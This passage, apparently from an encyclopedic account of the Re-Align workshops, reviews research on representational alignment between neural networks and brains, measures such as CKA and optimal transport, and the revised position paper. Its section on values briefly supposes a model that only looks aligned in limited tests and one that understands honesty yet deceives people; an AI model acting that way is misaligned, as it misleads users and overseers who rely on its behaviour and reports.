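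Researchers can also train a network on brain data directly. In 2022, Meenakshi Khosla and Leila Wehbe trained networks to predict human fMRI responses to natural scenes. Networks trained on high-level visual regions also showed some human-like behaviour, as they could classify objects and made similarity judgements like those of people.

### Models that learn from other models

In machine learning, the target is often another model. In knowledge distillation, a student network can copy either its teacher's outputs or its teacher's internal representations. In 2019, Yonglong Tian and colleagues proposed a way to copy the representations. They train a third function alongside the student to tell whether two sets of activations, one from each network, belong to the same scene. The student learns to make matching pairs easy for this function to recognise. The method works even when the two networks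 receive different kinds of input, such as colour photographs and depth images.

Researchers have since used alignment to train much larger systems. REPA aligns the hidden states of an image generator with those of the vision model DINOv2, which makes training 17.5 times faster. *Right Makes Might* (2026), which cites REPA, applies the same principle to reasoning by aligning the hidden states of a model's correct attempts at a problem during reinforcement learning. These methods show that representational alignment is a useful training signal, but not that human-like representations are better, because the targets come from machines.

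Sometimes researchers want less alignment. An ensemble combines the answers of several models and works best when they make different mistakes, but networks trained without any pressure to differ tend to end up alike. This is a practical reason for the call to ask how to decrease alignment as well as increase it.

Researchers can also use stitching to test whether similar representations are interchangeable. They connect the early layers of one network to the later layers of another and check whether the combined network can still do the task. In *Towards a Learning Theory of Representation Alignment*, Insulla, Huang and Rosasco (2025) relate properties of stitching to kernel alignment, the family of measures that includes CKA. Their theory connects a similarity score to task performance, which the score alone does not measure, though they describe the theory as a first step.

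### Alignment between people

The call also asked how alignment affects two systems' ability to communicate. Most of the position paper's evidence on this comes from people. In fMRI studies, a listener's brain activity comes to resemble the speaker's across many regions, but only when the listener understands the speaker. Adults and infants show a similar effect when they play together, but not when they play separately. When two people attach different meanings to the same words, communication is more likely to fail.

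In studies of teaching, too, closer neural alignment between teacher and student is associated with better learning. These findings are mostly correlations. Understanding could produce the alignment rather than result from it, and a shared stimulus can make two brains respond alike without communication.

### The afternoon panel

The afternoon panelists were Andrew Lampinen, Mariya Toneva, Been Kim, Aran Nayebi, Klaus Greff and SueYeon Chung. All except Nayebi and Chung co-wrote the revised position paper, and Nayebi had contributed to Thobani's paper on inter-animal transforms.

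ICLR names a moderator and a topic for the morning panel, but the schedule gives only six names for the afternoon one, so anyone who wants the arguments has to go to the recording. Lampinen is listed first and may have moderated, since ICLR put the moderator's name first for the morning panel.

Lampinen's own research bears on what the call asked about strategies and behaviour. Lampinen and colleagues found in 2024 that a network can represent two signals equally well and use them equally often, even when one accounts for much less of the variance in its activity. A measure such as CKA can therefore overlook a signal that the network relies on, as the results of Cloos and colleagues also suggest. The position paper calls this an unsolved problem for any measure used without independent information about which signals matter to the system.

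### Do similar representations bring similar behaviour?

A system's behaviour depends on its representation of a stimulus and on how it maps that representation to an output. For a stimulus s, one system produces h(f(s)) and the other k(g(s)), where f and g form the representations and h and k map them to outputs. If the outputs differ, the systems must differ in their representations, their mappings or both.

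However, matching outputs reveal little about how two systems work internally. In their position paper, Sucholutsky and colleagues compare such systems to quicksort and bubblesort, two algorithms that put a list in the same order by very different steps. Systems with similar representations early in processing can also diverge later and give different answers. They therefore conclude that representational alignment neither guarantees aligned outputs nor is required for them.

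Alignment is never perfect in practice, which weakens the guarantee further. If a system's decisions depend on a low-variance signal that CKA can miss, losing that signal could change the system's behaviour completely while barely changing its CKA score.

Sucholutsky and colleagues still think that representational alignment is worth studying as a way to improve behaviour. The representations a system starts with limit what it can easily learn to do, and what it learns to do reshapes its representations. When a model and a person disagree, examining their internal representations may also help to find the cause. This is a reasonable case for using representational alignment alongside direct work on outputs, but a weaker one for replacing that work, since the position paper's examples include models that become more aligned without performing better.

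### Values and risks

Inferring a model's values from its behaviour is harder. Developers usually try to align a model's values by training its behaviour. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, for example, people rate a model's answers, a second model learns to predict the ratings, and the first model learns to produce answers that score well. Sucholutsky and colleagues point out that a model that behaves well in a limited test may only look aligned, and may behave differently elsewhere.

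They see some promise in representation engineering, which Andy Zou and colleagues described in 2023. This involves looking for directions in a model's activations that relate to behaviours such as honesty, then pushing the activations along them to make the behaviour more likely. According to the position paper, this work hints that giving models a more human-like representational structure could help with value alignment, even if only as groundwork for more targeted methods.

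That inference is loose, because representation engineering requires access to a model's activations and a usable direction within them, and the direction would work just as well if no human brain had anything like it. Sharing a concept also does not mean sharing a value. A model could represent honesty exactly as people do and still deceive them, just as people who understand honesty sometimes deceive others. The position paper itself treats differences of opinion and differences of representation as separate in its discussion of human disagreement.

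The paper's discussion of risks is short. More human-like models could make it harder for people to tell whether a person or a machine produced something. Researchers also have to decide which people a model should resemble. They may make this choice without noticing, which could build biases into the system.

A model trained towards the average of one population could move away from another. This could easily happen with the odd-one-out method, because its training data pool the choices of many online participants into a single "representative" human. The position paper reviews evidence that people differ. A study of musical rhythm in 39 groups from 15 countries found preferences for simple ratios everywhere, but the strength of preference for particular rhythms varied a good deal from place to place. Across 41 languages, words for numbers and family relations had closely matching meanings,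 while words for common actions matched much less well.

Bridging carries a privacy risk too. The less scanning a system like MindEye2 needs from each new person, the easier it is to use on people who have not spent weeks as research subjects. Scotti and colleagues hope this will help doctors communicate with patients who are conscious but cannot move or speak. They also call for careful protection of brain data and for companies that collect it to be open about how they use it.

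## The revised position paper, reception and later editions

After the workshop, Re-Align announced that the organisers had updated the position paper with "new insights generated during the workshop". Comparing the 2023 text with the late 2024 revision shows that the contributed papers changed the position paper, but there is little sign of what the discussions added.

### What the contributed papers added

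The clearest link between the workshop and the revised position paper is the paper's table of example studies, which classifies each study by its data, systems, aim and alignment measure. The table grew from 23 rows to 58 and, according to its caption, features studies accepted to Re-Align. It includes sixteen workshop papers: eleven under measuring (one of them also under bridging), four under bridging alone, and one under increasing alignment. The 2023 table covered images, sound, video and text, and the workshop papers added colours, smells and phosphenes.

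Three workshop papers also added a new kind of alignment measure, based on optimal transport. RSA compares two tables of distances entry by entry, so researchers must already know which stimulus in one table corresponds to which in the other. Optimal transport drops that assumption. Suppose D holds the distances between colours as one group of people judges them, and D′ holds those of another group. The researchers look for weights Tᵢₖ, which set how strongly colour i in the first group is matched to colour k in the second, that minimise

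Σ (Dᵢⱼ − D′ₖₗ)² Tᵢₖ Tⱼₗ,

summed over all i, j, k and l, with the total weight of each colour fixed. They then check whether the best match pairs each colour with itself.

This is a harder test than RSA. Turning a perfectly even colour wheel, for example, changes none of the distances between its colours, so two groups could get a perfect RSA score even though no one could tell from the distances which colour is red. Genji Kawakita and colleagues applied the method to people's judgements of colour, Ken Takeda and colleagues to the brains of different mice, and Soh Takahashi and colleagues to neural networks and human behaviour.

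The revised paper also adds a passage on what researchers must report to identify a measure unambiguously, with CKA as the example. Besides the biased and unbiased estimators of HSIC, it describes a third, by Richard Lange and colleagues, which centres both matrices of inner products and uses only the entries below the diagonal. On the 99-to-1 example, the third estimator gives a CKA score of −0.32, between the scores from the other two.

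Researchers also convert CKA scores to distances in different ways. For a CKA of 0.9, 1 − CKA gives a distance of 0.10, and the arccosine gives 0.45. Some use a local version of CKA that considers only each stimulus's nearest neighbours. To make studies easier to compare, Nathan Cloos and colleagues are developing a Python package that collects existing implementations under common names.

This passage has the strongest link to the workshop of all the new text. It cites the workshop paper on biased CKA, and two of the three authors who joined for the revision, Cloos and Christopher Cueva, had presented their work on similarity scores in Vienna. But the estimators were already known, and Cloos and Cueva wrote a separate paper on standardising measures in 2024, so they might have raised the problem without the workshop.

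All the contributed papers were also written before the workshop met in Vienna. The citations to them show that the authors drew on the submissions, but not that a panel or conversation there changed anyone's mind.

### Changes with other likely sources

The third new author was Nikolaus Kriegeskorte, who led the development of RSA. In 2023, Sucholutsky and colleagues gave RSA a single entry in their list of alignment measures. The revised list has four ways of comparing tables of distances, and the text explains how to choose between rank correlation and Pearson correlation. Rank correlation ignores any change that leaves the distances in the same order, which makes it attractive for comparing models of the brain. However, it isn't differentiable, so researchers can't use it directly to train a network by gradient descent. Pearson correlation is differentiable, so they can use it both to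 describe alignment and to increase it. Kriegeskorte co-wrote most of the work cited on this point, so his joining explains the change better than the workshop does.

The passage on how different measures support different inferences was also in the 2023 version, including the 99-to-1 example, which the revision mainly made blunter. Sucholutsky and colleagues originally wrote that regression "might" show the two systems to be very similar. They expected RSA with ordinary Euclidean distances to show poor alignment, but added that RSA with other distances could detect the shared information. The revised version drops these qualifications, which makes it less accurate.

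The authors also added references to newer measures, including work by Sarah Harvey, who sat on the morning panel, and Alex Williams. Comments on an earlier version seem a simpler explanation for this than the panel, though the panel may have prompted it. The work predates the workshop, and the authors thank Williams and Mike Mozer for their comments but do not mention the workshop's participants. The 2023 text also invited suggestions from all readers, so some changes may have come from people who were not in Vienna.

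The revised paper contains less about value alignment, a topic in the workshop's call, than the original did. In 2023, Sucholutsky and colleagues suggested that people might trust AI systems more if they knew that the systems shared their representations of the world. They also hoped that further research would show whether guarantees about representational similarity could support value alignment. The revised passage omits both points but keeps the discussion of representation engineering and the warning about judging a model by its outputs. The paper still raises the question of which people a model should resemble, but only briefly, among the risks.

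The authors also cut a paragraph on the weaknesses of interpretability research, the study of how networks work internally. In it, they had warned that large models contain too many circuits for people to understand, even if researchers can explain some of them faithfully. These cuts may have been purely editorial, since the authors had turned a working paper into what they now call a Perspective. Nothing in the text links the cuts to the workshop.

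### How the workshop was received

The organisers thanked the speakers, authors and attendees for "a successful workshop", but their page gives no attendance figure or comments from participants, so the workshop's reception can only be judged from indirect evidence.

The workshop listed 99 reviewers, only eight of whom had co-written the 2023 position paper, so the organisers had attracted help from well beyond their own group. The list shows interest in the topic, but it is weak evidence of how the day went because people agree to review before a workshop takes place.

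Several participants in the first workshop returned for later editions. Dota Tianai Dong and Siddharth Suresh, who reviewed papers in 2024, helped organise the 2025 edition, and Stephanie Fu, another 2024 reviewer, became an organiser in 2026. Suresh had also contributed a paper to the first workshop. *Second Workshop on Representational Alignment (Re^2-Align)*, by Cheung, Dong and colleagues, lists 28 contributions for 2025. At least eight of these have an author who was an organiser, speaker, reviewer or contributor in 2024.

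People who thought the first workshop was a waste of time would probably not have returned, but there is no record of why others stayed away. Contributions fell from 36 to 28, which is weak evidence of declining interest because the total also depends on how many papers the organisers accepted.

### Singapore and the hackathons

The second edition took place in Singapore on 28 April 2025, again as part of ICLR. Ilia Sucholutsky, Lukas Muttenthaler and Erin Grant stayed on as organisers, and Brian Cheung of MIT joined them along with Dong and Suresh. The workshop now focused on when and why systems learn aligned representations, and how scientists and engineers can intervene on that alignment.

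The first workshop did not settle how to measure alignment. Re-Align acknowledged "numerous debates" about measures since the workshop and "little consensus" on which best identifies similarity. It cited four papers from 2024, including work by Cloos and colleagues and by Andrew Lampinen and colleagues. Both groups had questioned what similarity scores capture.

The organisers also suggested that authors use the position paper's terminology and formalism, but did not require it, and invited critiques of the framework. That was sensible while the framework was still under discussion, but it means that the number of submissions can't be used to measure how many researchers had adopted it.

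The organisers added a hackathon to make progress on the dispute over measures. They hoped hands-on work would clarify the consequences of each method, give researchers a common language and make results easier to reproduce. The programme also had a six-person panel that included Alex Williams and Iris Groen, who had both reviewed for the first workshop.

The same six organisers ran another hackathon on 14 August 2025 at the Cognitive Computational Neuroscience conference. The 105-minute session started with a tutorial on extracting a model's activations, comparing models and finding stimuli that expose differences between them. *Representational Alignment (Re^3-Align Collaborative Hackathon)*, by Cheung, Dong and colleagues, frames the event around the old question of how universal different systems' representations of the world are.

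Cheung had a stake in this question, having co-written *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024), which argues that AI models are converging on a shared representation of reality. To cover both sides, the hackathon had Blue Teams look for large groups of dissimilar models with highly aligned representations. Red Teams looked for differences between models similar enough that one would expect them to align.

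This is a good way to find striking cases, but it can't settle the question, because both teams can be right at once. CKA can miss low-variance signals, so a Blue Team could report a high score as evidence of universality while a Red Team showed that the same two models differ in a signal needed for some task. The teams would be disagreeing about which differences matter.

The choice of stimuli raises a similar problem. In the position paper, Sucholutsky and colleagues describe "controversial" stimuli, which researchers select or generate because two models represent them very differently. Researchers can show these stimuli to people or animals to find out which model fits better. These stimuli distinguish the models efficiently, but they exaggerate how much the models differ on ordinary images. Researchers would need to add a comparison on randomly chosen images before drawing conclusions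 about models in general from a Red Team's result.

Cheung and colleagues describe the plan for the August session and link to a recording, but do not report what the teams found. Re-Align called the previous year's hackathon "successful" in its announcement for 2026, but also gave no results.

### The 2026 edition

The third ICLR edition followed in April 2026. Its early announcement listed Dong, Fu and Suresh as organisers and none of the original five, although the conference programme later listed Grant among those giving the opening remarks. ICLR called it Re⁴-Align, which makes sense if the August hackathon counts as the third event.

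The organisers described this edition as a pivot from how researchers measure alignment to what they can conclude from it and do with it. It had two focus areas. The first, neural control, was about when alignment lets researchers intervene meaningfully on a system's behaviour. In AI, this could help developers build models that are safer and easier to steer. In neuroscience, it relates to how local neural activity produces the functions of the whole brain. The second was downstream behaviour, where the organisers wanted to move from asking "does the model know X?" to asking "can we steer when and how the model applies X?"

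The old question remained open after the change, since the organisers still wrote that research in the field diverges in its answers. But interventions can also help with measurement. For example, when Marin Dujmović and colleagues removed the patches from their images, they found that a network was less brain-like than its RSA score had suggested.

However, interventions are much easier in an artificial network than in a brain. Steering a model also shows only that the researchers have found a representation that affects its behaviour. They would need separate evidence from the brain to show that it uses a similar representation in the same way.

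The organisers also announced the Re-Align Challenge, a permanent successor to the hackathon. They promised standard sets of stimuli, collections of models, efficient implementations of the measures and a leaderboard. Participants could submit reports of up to five pages, including new stimuli, new measures and criticism of the challenge.

Shared code would remove some of the ambiguity that the revised position paper describes, because everyone would use the same estimator. But a leaderboard still ranks by a score, and the work of Jannis Ahlert and colleagues on Brain-Score and of Cloos and colleagues on optimised scores gives reason for caution. Researchers competing on a score have a reason to optimise for it, so the challenge's invitation to submit new measures and criticism may prove more useful than its rankings.
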